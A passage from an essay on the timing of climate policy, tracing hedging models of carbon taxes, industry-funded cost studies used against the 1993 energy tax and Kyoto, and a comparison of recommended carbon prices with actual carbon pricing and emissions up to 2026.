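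Economists call a promise time inconsistent if it makes sense today but the person who made it will later have good reason to break it. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) applied this idea to carbon taxes. A government announces a high tax so that firms will invest in low-carbon equipment. Once firms have invested, they cannot get their money back, and the government can lower the tax to get cheaper energy or more votes. Firms see this coming and do not invest. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) gave examples from then-recent energy policy of government commitments that lacked credibility.

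Suppose a clean plant costs a firm $20 more for every ton of CO2 it avoids, and the government promises a tax of $30 a ton. A firm that believes the promise builds the plant, but a firm that gives the tax an even chance of surviving expects to save only $15 a ton, so it doesn't build. To persuade this firm, the government would have to promise more than $40, and a later government would be even more tempted to cut a tax that high.

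A promise to tighten later is even harder to believe when the policy is a hedge, because the steep tax comes only if the news is bad. Few firms would build a plant in advance for a tax that will probably never come. If the news is bad, the economy will not have prepared, so closing the gap will cost more than the models assume and the later government will have a better excuse for not closing it.

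Mash and colleagues proposed delegation, an idea economists had developed for monetary policy, where many governments let an independent central bank set interest rates. A chapter published by Australia's Productivity Commission also drew on monetary history, and recommended preventing future governments from revising policies whenever it suits them. But a hedge depends on future governments revising their policies. One way to resolve this conflict is to bind them to a procedure instead of a price. Parson and Karwat mentioned laws that require later governments to revisit a question or to act on certain findings. They also mentioned long-lived emission permits, whose owners would lose money if a later government loosened the limit and so would fight to keep it. But a rule that forces action on new findings is only as reliable as those findings, and because of negative learning they advised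 care over which observations should trigger a change and how much corroboration to require.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner thought the difficulty went beyond incentives for firms. In *A Perfect Moral Storm* (2006), he argued that climate change is both a global problem and a problem between generations, and that we lack good theory for dealing with either. Each generation enjoys the benefits of its own emissions and passes much of the harm on to later ones, who then face the same temptation. He concluded that even people who had settled the other ethical questions might still fail to act, because the situation makes them vulnerable to what he called moral corruption, a readiness to accept bad arguments that suit them. If he is right, a generation that wants to avoid the cost will welcome advice to start small whether or not the advice is sound, and will just as easily welcome the next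 reason for waiting.

Gardiner's argument explains why governments are tempted, but not how often they give in. Some countries have raised their carbon prices over decades, while others have repealed theirs. Acting now also does not always require a sacrifice now. The Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, describes a proposal by the economist Laurence Kotlikoff and colleagues in which governments tax carbon now, give households back more than the tax raises, and borrow the difference. In their main case, people born in 2020 gain 1.17 percent of lifetime consumption. People born in 2075 pay extra taxes worth 1.36 percent of theirs but are still better off because they suffer less climate damage. The scheme still depends on later governments keeping a promise, in this case to repay the debt.

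### When learning favours a weaker start

None of this refutes the basic case for waiting to learn, which let the government in the ten-unit example start with 1.67 units instead of five. Economists had worked out the general principle for business investment. A company unsure whether a factory will be profitable can build it later, but can't easily recover its money once the factory is built, so waiting has value.

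Climate policy differs because mistakes in both directions are hard to reverse. Parson and Karwat report that the early studies found greater uncertainty to favour stronger action now and the prospect of learning to favour weaker action. Later work showed that each could favour stronger or weaker action, depending on the model. They also warn that adding a small chance of catastrophe to a model raises the average damage as well as the uncertainty, so a fair test of the effect of uncertainty has to spread the outcomes out without changing their average.

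Summers and Zeckhauser ran a test of this kind with a two-period model in which, if the damage was known, the best policy would make half of the cuts in each period. They then made the damage uncertain, equally likely to be 50 percent less or 50 percent more severe, with the government learning which between the periods. Where large cuts cost hardly more per ton than small ones, the share of cuts to make early fell from 50 percent to 38 percent, because the later government could catch up cheaply. Where costs rose with the fourth power of the cuts, the share rose to 52 percent. Both figures assume that harm grows with the square of the damage. Whether uncertainty raises or lowers the early share depends on how quickly costs climb when a government has to hurry. The model still assumes that the later government always speeds up its cuts when it should.

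Learning can do harm when several countries are involved. Parson and Karwat cite simple models in which the prospect of better information obstructs an agreement and leaves everyone worse off. This cannot happen with a single decision-maker.

They also wrote that every multi-period analysis still supported some immediate action. Webster's standard case is an exception, though he tested no policies between zero and $5. The right size for the first step is much less certain. Grubb, Wieners and Yang updated Grubb's old reply on timing in *Modeling myths*, and suggested that the best early spending could be several times larger if models allowed early cuts to make later ones cheaper.

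### What a model cannot supply

The chance that a later government tightens is an input to all of these models. I made up the one half in the example, and Webster acknowledged that he had little to guide his choice of cost penalty. He thought experts might find it easier to judge how much later decisions would follow habit rather than good policy. Until someone estimates the chance of tightening, the models can show how much the advice depends on reliable tightening, but not how reliable real governments are.

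They also do not show whether the first step changes the odds of the second, which may matter more than the size of the first step. If a first cut of 3.75 sets a precedent and raises the chance of later tightening from 50 to 75 percent, the expected cost falls from 37.5 to 29.7. If the later government instead considers the problem dealt with, and its chance of tightening drops to 25 percent, the expected cost rises to 45.3, slightly more than the 44.4 expected from a first cut of 1.67 with the odds unchanged. Both reactions are plausible, and only evidence of how people and governments have behaved after a first step can show which is more common.

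## How the advice was used in the politics of Kyoto

The advice to wait is older than the models that put numbers on it. In 1983 the US National Academy of Sciences, which advises the federal government, published a survey called *Changing Climate*. *Weaponizing economics*, by the historian Benjamin Franta (2021), starts with that survey and follows economists' arguments through three decades of American climate politics. It draws mainly on congressional records, the trade press, consultants' reports and an interview with one of the consultants.

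Most of the scientists who wrote for the survey warned of serious harm. The oceanographer Roger Revelle wrote that if the West Antarctic ice sheet broke up, the sea would flood every existing port and much of the world's most crowded farmland. The two economists were calmer. Thomas Schelling of Harvard thought that people could migrate and adapt. Nordhaus agreed that adaptation, or deliberately modifying the climate, would probably cost less than taxing fossil fuels. Neither gave a detailed analysis. William Nierenberg, the physicist who chaired the committee, sided with them in the summary, writing that it was "probably wiser not to act aggressively" while the consequences were unknown.

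Nierenberg argued from uncertainty, as a hedger would, but he listed only the ways things might turn out well, such as low emissions or mild effects. Franta objects that by the same logic the outcome could be worse than expected. A hedger has to weigh both possibilities, and when Nordhaus worked through the numbers in 1991, he did favour small early cuts. By then the Reagan administration had already used the survey to promote coal, according to the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, whom Franta cites.

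### The energy tax of 1993

In 1991 the American Petroleum Institute (API), the US oil industry's main trade association, commissioned a study from the consulting firm Charles River Associates. Its author, David Montgomery, had worked in government under three presidents. He estimated that a 20 percent cut in CO2 emissions would require a tax of $200 per ton of carbon (about $55 per ton of CO2) and would lower national output by 1.7 percent by 2020. He also claimed that warming would do no economic damage before 2100 and would never cost more than 0.5 percent of output. That 0.5 percent limit is half the figure Nordhaus used that year, and Franta finds little evidence for it.

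The estimates got larger as people repeated them. William O'Keefe, the API's executive vice president, wrote to *The New York Times* in 1992 that merely holding emissions at their current level could require the $200 tax and cost 2 percent of output within the decade. He called Charles River Associates "an economics research organization" and did not mention that the API had paid for the study, though the study itself acknowledged the funding.

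A year later the Clinton administration proposed an energy tax based partly on carbon content, known as the BTU tax after the British thermal unit, a measure of heat. It came closer to the hedgers' first step than any other American proposal of the decade, because it was a broad tax that later governments could have raised. The API hired Montgomery again, this time through the firm DRI-McGraw Hill, and he estimated that the tax would cost $73 billion in output and nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998. He acknowledged at a press conference that monetary policy could offset some of the loss, but the API left that out of its public figures. Neither he nor the API counted any benefit from the tax.

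The API and other industry groups then formed the American Energy Alliance, which spent millions of dollars threatening the re-election of Democratic senators in closely contested states. The tax failed in the Senate. *The Economics of "When" Flexibility* (Toman, Morgenstern and Anderson, 1999) notes that the administration's climate plan ended up entirely voluntary.

In this case the lobby fought even the small first step. Montgomery argued that energy taxes are a bad kind of tax because they fall on a narrow part of the economy, not that the tax should be smaller or start later. The hedging models were of little use for that argument, since most of them recommended a carbon tax.

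### A timetable borrowed from the ozone talks

Meanwhile, diplomats were working towards national emissions limits with deadlines. Toman and his co-authors at Resources for the Future, a Washington research institute, concluded that the negotiators had made their main choices with little economic analysis.

The pattern goes back to a conference in Toronto in 1988, where several hundred politicians, officials and scientists from 46 countries proposed cutting world CO2 emissions by 20 percent by 2005. They knew that stabilising the concentration of CO2 would take a much larger cut. Toman and colleagues spoke to Howard Ferguson, the conference's director, and report that the participants wanted a target large enough to signal serious change and small enough for governments to find plausible.

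The first cut in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, was also 20 percent. Toman and colleagues suspected that climate negotiators had followed that treaty too closely, since many of the same people and institutions took part in both. Timing was hardly an issue for ozone. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that an 80 percent cut would bring the United States $6.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from avoided cancer deaths, or about 200 times the $31 billion cost. Chemical companies were also close to having substitutes. Nobody could make a comparable calculation for climate change. The influence of the ozone treaty is a conjecture, but it would explain why negotiators argued about percentages and dates and gave little attention to a rising price on emissions or a plan that depended on what scientists learned.

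In 1995, 120 governments agreed in the Berlin Mandate to negotiate binding targets and timetables for industrial countries only. The idea of cutting later did reach people who followed the talks. *Climate Science and National Interests*, a 1996 article in the magazine *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes a suggestion to let emissions "grow rapidly" in the near term and keep serious restrictions for the future. The article says negotiators might find this rational because it would give them time to confirm that the climate was changing before they did anything drastic. This version kept the advice about learning first and tightening later, but left out the early tax.

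Richels and his co-authors addressed the Berlin talks directly in a 1996 workshop volume edited by Nakićenović and colleagues. They estimated the cost of a 20 percent emissions cut by 2010, which was close to a proposal from an alliance of small island states. Averaged across their models, the cut reduced rich countries' output by 2.4 percent after about 25 years, or by less than 1 percent if those countries could pay for cheaper cuts elsewhere. Even when the economists let rich countries choose their own timing, the emissions budget was too tight to postpone every cut, and the best path kept emissions below business as usual from the early years.

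### The consultants and the Senate

The API paid for further work by Charles River Associates in 1996. Montgomery and two new colleagues, Paul Bernstein and Thomas Rutherford, presented it at that year's UN climate conference, accompanied by API staff. They estimated that cutting emissions to 20 percent below the 1990 level by 2005 could cost developed countries 3.5 percent of output and cost developing countries, whose export markets would shrink, about half as much. That is somewhat higher than the figure from Richels and his co-authors, who considered a cut due five years later and also expected developing countries to lose trade.

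The two groups used their figures very differently. Richels and his co-authors warned that cost was only one consideration, and looked for cheaper ways to get similar environmental benefits.

According to Franta's reconstruction, the consultants assumed in 1997 that without a climate policy, emissions in rich countries would rise by about 60 percent by 2030. They compared this with a path that returned to the 1990 level by 2010 or went 10 percent below it. They assumed that most of the difference would have to come from using less energy, and calculated how far energy prices would have to rise to achieve that. This gave a price of $200 to $350 per ton of carbon in 2010, rising to $430 to $580 in 2030. The price stopped rising once it was high enough to bring in a carbon-free source of energy, which they assumed would permanently cost six times as much as fossil fuel, or four times in the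 optimistic case. They gave no value to avoided warming or cleaner air.

With those assumptions, every limit on emissions must show a loss. Bernstein told Franta in a 2017 interview that "the models we had did not look at the benefit side." He thought the API knew the models would show a cost, and that this suited it. In his view, the models could show which of several policies would achieve the same climate result most cheaply, but not whether any of them was worth having.

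In June and July 1997 this work reached the Senate, where Montgomery urged delay in testimony to a Foreign Relations subcommittee under Senator Chuck Hagel. Hagel and Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, a coal state, then sponsored a resolution on the coming treaty. It declared that the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or any that limited rich countries' emissions unless developing countries also took on scheduled commitments in the same period. The Senate passed it 95 to 0 on 25 July.

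Hagel told the Senate that, according to Charles River Associates, holding emissions at their 1990 level "would reduce economic growth by one percent a year," rising later to 3 percent. A listener could easily take this to mean a slower rate of growth every year. An advertisement by the oil company Mobil gave Charles River Associates' estimate as a loss of $105 billion in 2010, which was a little over 1 percent of American output in 1997. An economy that grows by 1.5 percent a year instead of 2.5 percent is about 9 percent smaller after a decade, a much larger loss than the one in Mobil's advertisement. Hagel did not mention who had paid for the study.

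It is hard to say how much the study influenced the vote. Neither condition in the resolution depends on the consultants' figures. Toman and colleagues report that many members of Congress were worried about exempting developing countries because they saw it as a large benefit to rising competitors in trade and industry. The unanimous vote also included senators who wanted a treaty and were content to set terms for it. The resolution contains nothing about learning or about a later, larger step.

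### "Well after 2010"

Charles River Associates came closest to the hedging literature later in 1997, in a report for the American Automobile Manufacturers Association. The consultants wrote that there was "no need to depart from baseline emissions until well after 2010," and that emissions could rise significantly until 2020 even if the world decided to hold CO2 at 350 parts per million. Franta answers that continued emissions would necessarily raise the concentration, which was about 410 by the time he wrote. The consultants may have meant that the world could go above 350 and return later, as some published paths allowed, but that would take a long period of extremely low emissions.

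The sentence about 2010 resembles the conclusion Wigley, Richels and Edmonds had reached a year earlier. A lobbyist could also have cited Manne's emissions curve quite accurately, since it stayed close to the base case until 2020.

That curve, however, came with a carbon tax, and Manne wrote that it was "misleading" to read hedging strategies as an argument for doing nothing. The tax is hard to see on an emissions chart because such a small tax barely changes emissions.

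The two groups also treated uncertainty differently. Manne's analogy of a driver in the fog allowed for both good and bad surprises. Montgomery told a House committee in 1997 that the uncertainties about the cost of emission limits were "all on the upside," meaning the true cost could only be higher than his estimate. Mobil's advertisements cited his firm's estimates alongside the claim that climatologists were unsure whether greenhouse gases were linked to warming at all. The lobby treated doubt about both the climate and the cost of acting as a reason to wait.

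A month before Kyoto, the industry was running a $13 million advertising campaign, the Global Climate Information Project, in which it told Americans that a treaty would "raise the cost of just about everything."

### Kyoto's targets and their academic critics

Negotiators in Kyoto agreed in December 1997 that industrial countries would bring their average emissions for 2008 to 2012 about 5 percent below the 1990 level. The cut was 7 percent for the United States, 6 percent for Japan and 8 percent for the European Union. Toman and colleagues calculated from a government forecast that, because American emissions were growing, the United States would have to emit about a third less than it otherwise would to meet its target.

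For the United States, at least, this was a much larger first step than the hedgers had proposed, and it set a limit on emissions instead of a price. A government that sets a limit knows how many tons will be cut but not the cost, while one that sets a price knows what a ton of cuts will cost but not how many tons it will get. Toman and colleagues drew on a result by the economist Martin Weitzman to explain why this matters. Suppose a ton of emissions does $10 of harm, and nobody knows whether the last ton needed to meet a target will cost $5 or $50 to remove. With a $10 tax, firms stop cutting when a ton costs more than $10, but with a fixed target they may have to spend $50 to prevent $10 of harm. Fixed limits make sense when a little extra pollution is very dangerous, but one year's CO2 adds little to the stock in the atmosphere, so each extra ton does about as much harm as the last.

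Toman and colleagues also cited Manne and Richels, who calculated that meeting the Kyoto targets first and then taking the cheapest route to a ceiling of 550 parts per million would cost 40 percent more than taking the cheapest route from the start. Manne and Richels acknowledged that a ceiling well below 550 could change this conclusion. The goal governments later chose in the Paris Agreement implies a much lower ceiling.

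Some of Kyoto's critics wanted more long-term action. In *What Does Stabilizing Greenhouse Gas Concentrations Mean?*, Jacoby, Schmalensee and Reiner complained in 1996 that governments were discussing goals for the next century alongside policies for the next decade without connecting them. On the IPCC's path to 550 parts per million, worldwide emissions per person could never exceed a quarter of the rich countries' 1990 level. Shortly before Kyoto, Jacoby, Prinn and Schmalensee turned this into advice in *Needed*. All four worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

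They examined the European Union's proposal, one of the toughest on the table, for industrial countries to cut their CO2 emissions to 15 percent below the 1990 level by 2010. In their model, holding emissions at that level for the rest of the century lowered projected warming in 2100 by only about 20 percent, because emissions in developing countries kept growing. They concluded that such a policy would be inadequate if climate change proved serious and very wasteful if it did not. Reaching 550 parts per million without developing countries' participation would require rich countries' emissions to fall below zero around the middle of the century.

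Jacoby and colleagues therefore wanted governments to prepare for a large second step. They recommended investing in carbon-free energy, building a treaty that countries could tighten or loosen as the science developed, and creating a way to pay poor countries for cutting emissions. Their model was the world trade system, which had taken 50 years to build. They thought near-term limits could be "a valuable first step" if governments designed them with the second step in mind. They called it irresponsible to ignore the risk of serious warming, and compared doing so to smelling smoke at home and waiting for flames before acting.

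They agreed with the Senate on one point, that a treaty without developing countries could not succeed. But they thought poor countries were unlikely even to slow their emissions unless rich ones acted first and helped to pay, whereas the Senate wanted both to take on commitments in the same period. They also complained that politicians "love to call for more research instead of more regulation" while the countries best able to develop clean technology were spending little on it, and less each year.

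They identified the weak point in their advice themselves. They wrote that no government could bind its successors, which made any promise of deep later cuts hard to believe. This applies equally to a promise to build institutions.

Those who defended early action argued mainly that future politicians might not make the cuts left to them. The Pew Center on Global Climate Change, an American policy institute that favoured action, held a workshop of scientists and economists in October 2001. Its brief, *The Timing of Climate Change Policy*, sums up the case for acting early. The cheapest path in some models leaves future politicians to make sudden, deep cuts, and they may balk, just as Congress can be reluctant to end a temporary tax cut. The brief adds the familiar argument that waiting slows the development of technology, and says that early limits would show what cuts actually cost.

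The workshop's participants wanted "immediate, moderate restrictions" and an early announcement that these would tighten. One economic experiment suggested that advance notice could lower costs by as much as 40 percent. By 2001, economists on both sides of the timing dispute supported starting modestly and tightening over time. They disagreed mostly about how far to trust later governments, and neither side recommended what the oil industry wanted.

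### Who paid for the academic work

Industry money also supported some of the academic research. Richels worked for the Electric Power Research Institute, which American electricity companies fund. The institute helped pay for the 1996 workshop, along with the US National Science Foundation, Yale University, the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and the host institute in Austria. Stanford's Center for Economic Policy Research paid for Manne's summary of the seven models. According to Franta, fossil fuel companies helped fund both the Energy Modeling Forum, which organised the comparison, and the MIT programme that Jacoby and Prinn directed. Jacoby, Schmalensee and Reiner first presented their paper at a Paris conference sponsored by an international petroleum industry association.

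Richels and his co-authors ruled out indefinite delay, and the MIT group called for a treaty that could, if necessary, bring about very large cuts, so the funders did not get a simple endorsement of delay. Money can still affect which questions researchers ask. Industry had more use for studies of what cuts would cost than for studies of the damage warming would do, but by Yohe's estimate the damage most needed study. Franta does not show that funders shaped the academic results, although Bernstein told him that the work of Bernstein's firm resembled MIT's. Franta discloses that he has been a consulting expert in lawsuits over climate change.

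### Withdrawal and the 18 percent goal

After Kyoto the API paid Montgomery and Bernstein for another report, in which they estimated that the treaty would cost the United States $100 billion a year, ten times the Clinton administration's figure. Senators quoted it against the treaty. President Clinton never submitted the treaty for a vote, though Franta writes that the Senate refused to ratify it. The API meanwhile proposed a programme of voluntary action in place of the treaty.

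President George W. Bush withdrew from Kyoto in 2001, citing its cost to the economy, its exemption of developing countries, and gaps in the science. Franta found a State Department memorandum prepared for a meeting with the Global Climate Coalition, an alliance of fossil fuel companies and other opponents of climate policy. It shows that officials privately told the coalition that the administration had heeded its requests.

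In February 2002 Bush announced a voluntary goal of cutting greenhouse gas emissions per dollar of economic output by 18 percent in ten years. Total emissions could rise even if the country met this goal. If the economy grew 3 percent a year, it would be 34 percent larger after ten years, and total emissions would be about 10 percent higher (1.34 × 0.82 = 1.10).

Bush also said that if progress by 2012 was insufficient, and sound science justified more, the country would respond with further measures, possibly including a market-based programme. On paper, this was closer to a hedge than anything else the US government adopted between 1983 and 2002, because it had a modest start, a date for review and a conditional second step. But it had no carbon price for a later government to raise, and no rule obliged anyone to act on the review.

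Rejecting Kyoto's large first step was compatible with the hedgers' advice, but replacing it with a voluntary goal instead of a small tax was not. Meanwhile, the IPCC's range for warming by 2100 rose from 1 to 3.5°C in its 1995 assessment to 1.4 to 5.8°C in 2001, partly because the later scenarios assumed less sulphur pollution, which cools the planet. By the test used here, the United States deferred its first step.

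### What would show that the argument caused delay

From 1983 to 2002, politicians and lobbyists used economics to resist climate policy, but there is little evidence that the hedging argument in particular delayed anything. Franta's documents mostly concern studies of what a given target would cost. Hedging studies estimate how much is worth doing while the danger remains uncertain, and in the 1990s the estimate was nearly always more than nothing. Franta quotes only one explicit claim about timing from the consultants' reports, and it comes from the report for the car manufacturers.

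Even for the cost studies, it is easier to show that politicians cited them than that they changed decisions. Senators quoted Charles River Associates from 1997 until 2015, and in 2017 President Trump cited a report by Montgomery, Bernstein and others when he announced that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement. But a senator from a coal state who quotes a study may have made up his mind long before reading it. The 2001 memorandum is stronger evidence, because in it officials connected a decision with the industry's requests, but it concerns industry pressure rather than the advice to start small.

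Proving that the hedging argument caused delay would require a private record of a decision. This could be a memorandum in which an official dropped a carbon tax they had favoured because models showed that emissions could safely rise until 2020, or minutes in which a trade association chose "start later" as its message because lawmakers who accepted the science found it persuasive. A vote count showing that the argument had won over undecided senators would also help. Neither Franta nor Toman and colleagues present anything of this kind. This is only weak evidence that the argument had no effect, since speeches and press reports rarely record why someone quietly gave up on a policy, and company archives may hold more.

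An equally good or better explanation of the events is that the industry did not need the hedging models to oppose climate policy. In 1993 it defeated a tax of the general kind that most hedgers wanted by arguing that the tax would lead to job losses, and it kept arguing from cost and doubts about the science for the rest of the decade. Bernstein later complained about how opponents had used his firm's reports: "we found some job losses, so we should do nothing."

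## Emissions, carbon prices and research spending against the advice

Manne and Yohe attached their prices to particular years, so anyone can compare the advice with what governments did. Most of Manne's seven models gave a price for 2000 of $5 to $10 per ton of carbon, or $1.40 to $2.70 per ton of CO2. American consumer prices are roughly two and a half times their 1990 level, so that range is about $3.40 to $6.80 in today's money. Yohe's prices, which assume a 5 percent chance of high damage, come to about $6.50 to $8.20 for 2010 and $11.60 to $13 for 2020.

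In the models, these prices applied to every ton emitted worldwide, so the fair comparison is a world average that counts unpriced tons as zero. A rough estimate of that average is the average price on priced emissions multiplied by the share of emissions that are priced.

| Year | Advice, 1990 dollars per ton of carbon | Advice, today's dollars per ton of CO2 | What happened | Rough world average, today's dollars per ton of CO2 |
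|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 5 to 10 | 3.40 to 6.80 | A few northern European countries taxed carbon | Close to zero |
| 2010 | 9.50 to 12 | 6.50 to 8.20 | 7 percent of CO2 emissions carried a price | 2 at most |
| 2020 | 17 to 19 | 11.60 to 13 | Perhaps a fifth of emissions carried a price | About 3 |
| After 2020 | About 11 if the news is good, over 100 if bad | 7.50 if the news is good, over 68 if bad | In 2026, 29 percent of emissions carried a price, averaging $21 | About 6 |

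### A first step 25 years late

The figure of 7 percent for 2010 comes from Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. Even if emitters had paid $30 in today's money for each of those tons, the world average would have been about $2 a ton.

The 2020 entry is an interpolation. Zawya's *Global carbon emissions pricing raised record 107bln in 2025* (2026), a Reuters report on the World Bank's yearly survey, gives an average price of $10 per ton of CO2 in 2016 and nearly $21 in 2026. According to S&P Global, carbon prices covered 24 percent of greenhouse gas emissions in 2023 and 28 percent in 2024, when China extended its permit market from power stations to industry. If price and coverage both grew steadily, about a fifth of emissions were priced in 2020, at an average of about $13 per ton. Averaged over all the world's emissions, that is roughly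 $2.60 per ton, or a little over $3 in today's dollars.

The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) lists 87 carbon pricing policies in 2026, covering just over 29 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. A $21 price on 29 percent of emissions averages about $6 across all emissions. That is within the range the models gave for 2000, so, measured by price, the world took the recommended first step about 25 years late.

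A carbon price that covers only some emissions is also less efficient than a uniform one. If cuts rise in proportion to the price, charging $21 on 29 percent of emissions removes as many tons as charging $6 on all of them, but at more than three times the cost, because the priced firms have to make expensive cuts while everyone else ignores cheap ones. Firms also don't pay $21 on every priced ton. Governments raised $107 billion from carbon pricing in 2025, or only about $6 per covered ton, mostly because they give many permits away.

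The world average carbon price of $3 in 2020 understates what some governments did, because efficiency rules, fuel taxes and subsidies for clean power also cut emissions. Subsidies for fossil fuels raise them. But the hedgers wanted a carbon price partly because a later government can raise it quickly, and most of the world's emissions had no carbon price.

Research made up half of Manne's first step and most of Lempert and Hammitt's. Rich countries in the International Energy Agency spent most heavily on energy research around 1980, after the oil shocks, and had cut those budgets deeply by the time the hedging studies came out. Jacoby and his colleagues at MIT complained about the decline in 1997. The budgets later recovered in money terms, though not as a share of national income. Public energy research was at a low point during the decade that Lempert and Hammitt wanted to devote to preparing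 technology.

The growth of solar and wind power since the Paris Agreement has nevertheless continuously outpaced even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UN Environment Programme's summary of its latest annual Emissions Gap Report, reprinted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). Much of the fall in the cost of solar and wind came from building and selling them, often with subsidies, which fits Grubb's side of the 1990s argument better than the case for waiting until the technology was ready. A hedger who looked only at research budgets would have missed these subsidies, which were among the more effective first steps that governments took.

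### Why rising emissions were not a breach

Fossil fuel emissions of CO2 grew from about 25 billion tons in 2000 to more than 33 billion in 2010, according to *Global carbon budget* (2026), a summary of the Global Carbon Project's latest figures by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They will be about 38 billion in 2026. Emissions would also have been rising in 2020 if the world had followed the economists' advice exactly, because the best path in Manne's comparison stayed close to the base case until then, and base-case emissions rose throughout the century. The rise therefore doesn't prove that the world ignored the economists, though people often cite it as proof.

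The level of emissions does not settle the question either, because whether it looks better than no policy or worse than a hedge depends on the forecast used for comparison. *Evolution of modeling of the economics of global warming* (Nordhaus, 2018) checks the forecasts that Nordhaus's own model made in 1992. The model projected 42.3 billion tons of industrial CO2 for 2015 if governments did nothing, and the actual figure was 35.7 billion, or 15 percent less. Yohe's middle path, however, had emissions of 9 billion tons of carbon (33 billion tons of CO2) in 2020 under a light hedge, and fossil fuel emissions alone had passed that level by about 2010.

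Nordhaus's emissions forecast was too high because he underestimated how fast the world would reduce the carbon it emitted per dollar of output. Weak economic growth does not explain the error. World output in 2015 was 35 percent larger than he had projected, though most of that difference came from a change in how he compared incomes across countries. Climate policy caused some of the fall in carbon per dollar and some would have happened anyway, but his comparison does not separate the two.

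The carbon price is therefore a better test of the first step than the emissions curve, and it is easy to check whether a government collects one.

### What scientists and economists knew by 2021

The 1996 comparison assumed that the decision-maker would learn the truth about climate sensitivity and damage just after 2020. The IPCC published its assessment of the physical science at almost exactly that time, in August 2021.

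Later estimates of climate sensitivity were close to the base case. Central estimates in the 1990s were around 2.5°C, and the bad case was 2.3°C higher, near 4.8°C. In 2021 the IPCC's best estimate was 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. A sensitivity as high as the bad case remained possible, but scientists had better reasons than in 1996 to think it unlikely.

The news on damage was worse, and much less settled. In the 1992 version of Nordhaus's model, 3°C of warming cost 1.3 percent of world output. The bad case of 1996 multiplied base damage by 7.8, which would raise the loss to about 10 percent. Nordhaus raised his own figure to 2.1 percent in the 2016 version. Hänsel, Drupp and Johansson (2020), in *Climate economics support for the UN climate targets*, preferred an estimate of 6.7 percent from a newer literature review by Peter Howard and Thomas Sterner. They noted that recent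 statistical studies and expert surveys suggested about 10 percent or more. By 2020, published estimates therefore ranged from a little above the old base case to the old bad case.

A spread that wide does not resolve the uncertainty in the sense used in the models. Part of the disagreement is about how to count the evidence. Nordhaus calibrated his damage figure to a survey of earlier estimates, and Howard and Sterner found that the survey had counted some work more than once because several entries drew on the same sources. Correcting for this raised the damage estimate. But some of the high estimates rely on expert opinion, which was also the weakness of the damage figures in 1996.

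The learning part of the hedge did take place, but it was weakest on damage, which Yohe thought mattered most. Yohe had estimated that early knowledge about damage was worth almost 30 times as much as early knowledge about climate sensitivity. By 2021 scientists had learned a fair amount about sensitivity, while economists still disagreed about damage by a factor of five.

Governments should respond to new evidence even when it doesn't settle how bad the damage will be. In the ten-unit example used earlier, the best first cut is 1.67 units when the bad case has a 20 percent chance. If research raised that chance to 50 percent and the government still had two periods left, the best immediate cut would double to 3.33 units. In 1996 the modellers gave high damage a 5 percent chance. Few people who have read the later estimates would put it that low now, so a government using the same models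 in 2021 should have wanted a higher price than the one scheduled for 2020, even without knowing whether damage would be high.

Nothing in this record justifies having waited to take the first step. The best estimate of climate sensitivity rose slightly and the estimates of damage rose a good deal, so the postponement between 2000 and the 2020s was deferral by the world as a whole, although some countries started on time.

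### Policy since 2020

After bad news, the carbon price in the 1996 models rose above $100 per ton of carbon, and above $1,000 in some of them. In today's money, those thresholds are $68 and $680 per ton of CO2. In Yohe's version, world emissions fell by a third between 2020 and 2030.

Actual carbon prices rose by 7 percent in the year to May 2026 and, before allowing for inflation, have doubled in ten years. Greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tons in 2025, counting gases other than carbon dioxide by their warming effect. That was about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, too small a difference for UNEP to tell whether emissions were falling, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026). If countries fully carried out their latest pledges, emissions would fall by 5 to 8 percent by 2030 and 11 to 15 percent by 2035. UNEP's path for returning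 to 1.5°C of warming by 2100 requires cuts of 18 percent and 45 percent by those dates.

If current policies continue, UNEP expects 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and more after that. Carrying out countries' pledges would lower this to 2.6°C, and also meeting their net-zero targets would lower it to about 2.1°C. The gap of about 0.7°C between current policies and net-zero targets roughly measures how much governments have promised for later but not yet legislated.

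The gap between what countries have pledged and what their policies would deliver appeared to narrow in 2026, mainly because of an accounting change, according to UNEP. The United States had withdrawn from the Paris Agreement, so the analysts replaced its pledge with its current policies. Without that change, governments had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges. Inger Andersen, who heads UNEP, said in National Herald's *World must cut emissions by 18 pc by 2030*, "We procrastinated, and now we are saying this window has closed."

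Policy has still tightened somewhat. When governments adopted the Paris Agreement in 2015, projections were for 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century, according to the UNEP text in Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections*. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) lowered the projection for current policies to 2.8°C, from 3.1°C a year earlier, but attributed some of the drop to changes in method.

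The emissions data are firmer evidence of a change. Total CO2 emissions, including those from clearing forests, grew by 0.3 percent a year over the last decade, down from 1.7 percent in the decade before. Between 2016 and 2025, forty economies, with about a quarter of fossil emissions, cut theirs significantly while still growing economically, up from 22 in the previous decade. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now offset about two-thirds of the growth in emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise cause.

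The Global Carbon Project expects fossil emissions to fall by 0.4 percent in 2026, but attributes much of the drop in oil use to the energy shock from the conflict in Iran. Glen Peters, one of the researchers involved, warned that a one-year fall is not a peak unless structural change drives it. Emissions from burning and clearing land rose, so total CO2 emissions went up.

Since 2020, governments have therefore done more than the good-news branch of the 1996 models required and far less than the bad-news branch did. In the good-news branch, emissions would keep rising for decades, but actual emissions have almost stopped rising. In the bad-news branch, emissions would by now be falling by several percent a year, with a carbon price more than ten times the actual world average. Because the damage estimates are so unsettled, a hedger would recommend some intermediate response, but it is hard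 to find a published model from the 2020s that supports one this small.

### The same year in two editions of one model

The advice also changed. Nordhaus has revised his model, DICE (the Dynamic Integrated Climate–Economy model), many times since it first appeared in 1992. In a 2018 paper, he reran the original version and compared it with the 2016 one, so we can see what each implied for the same year.

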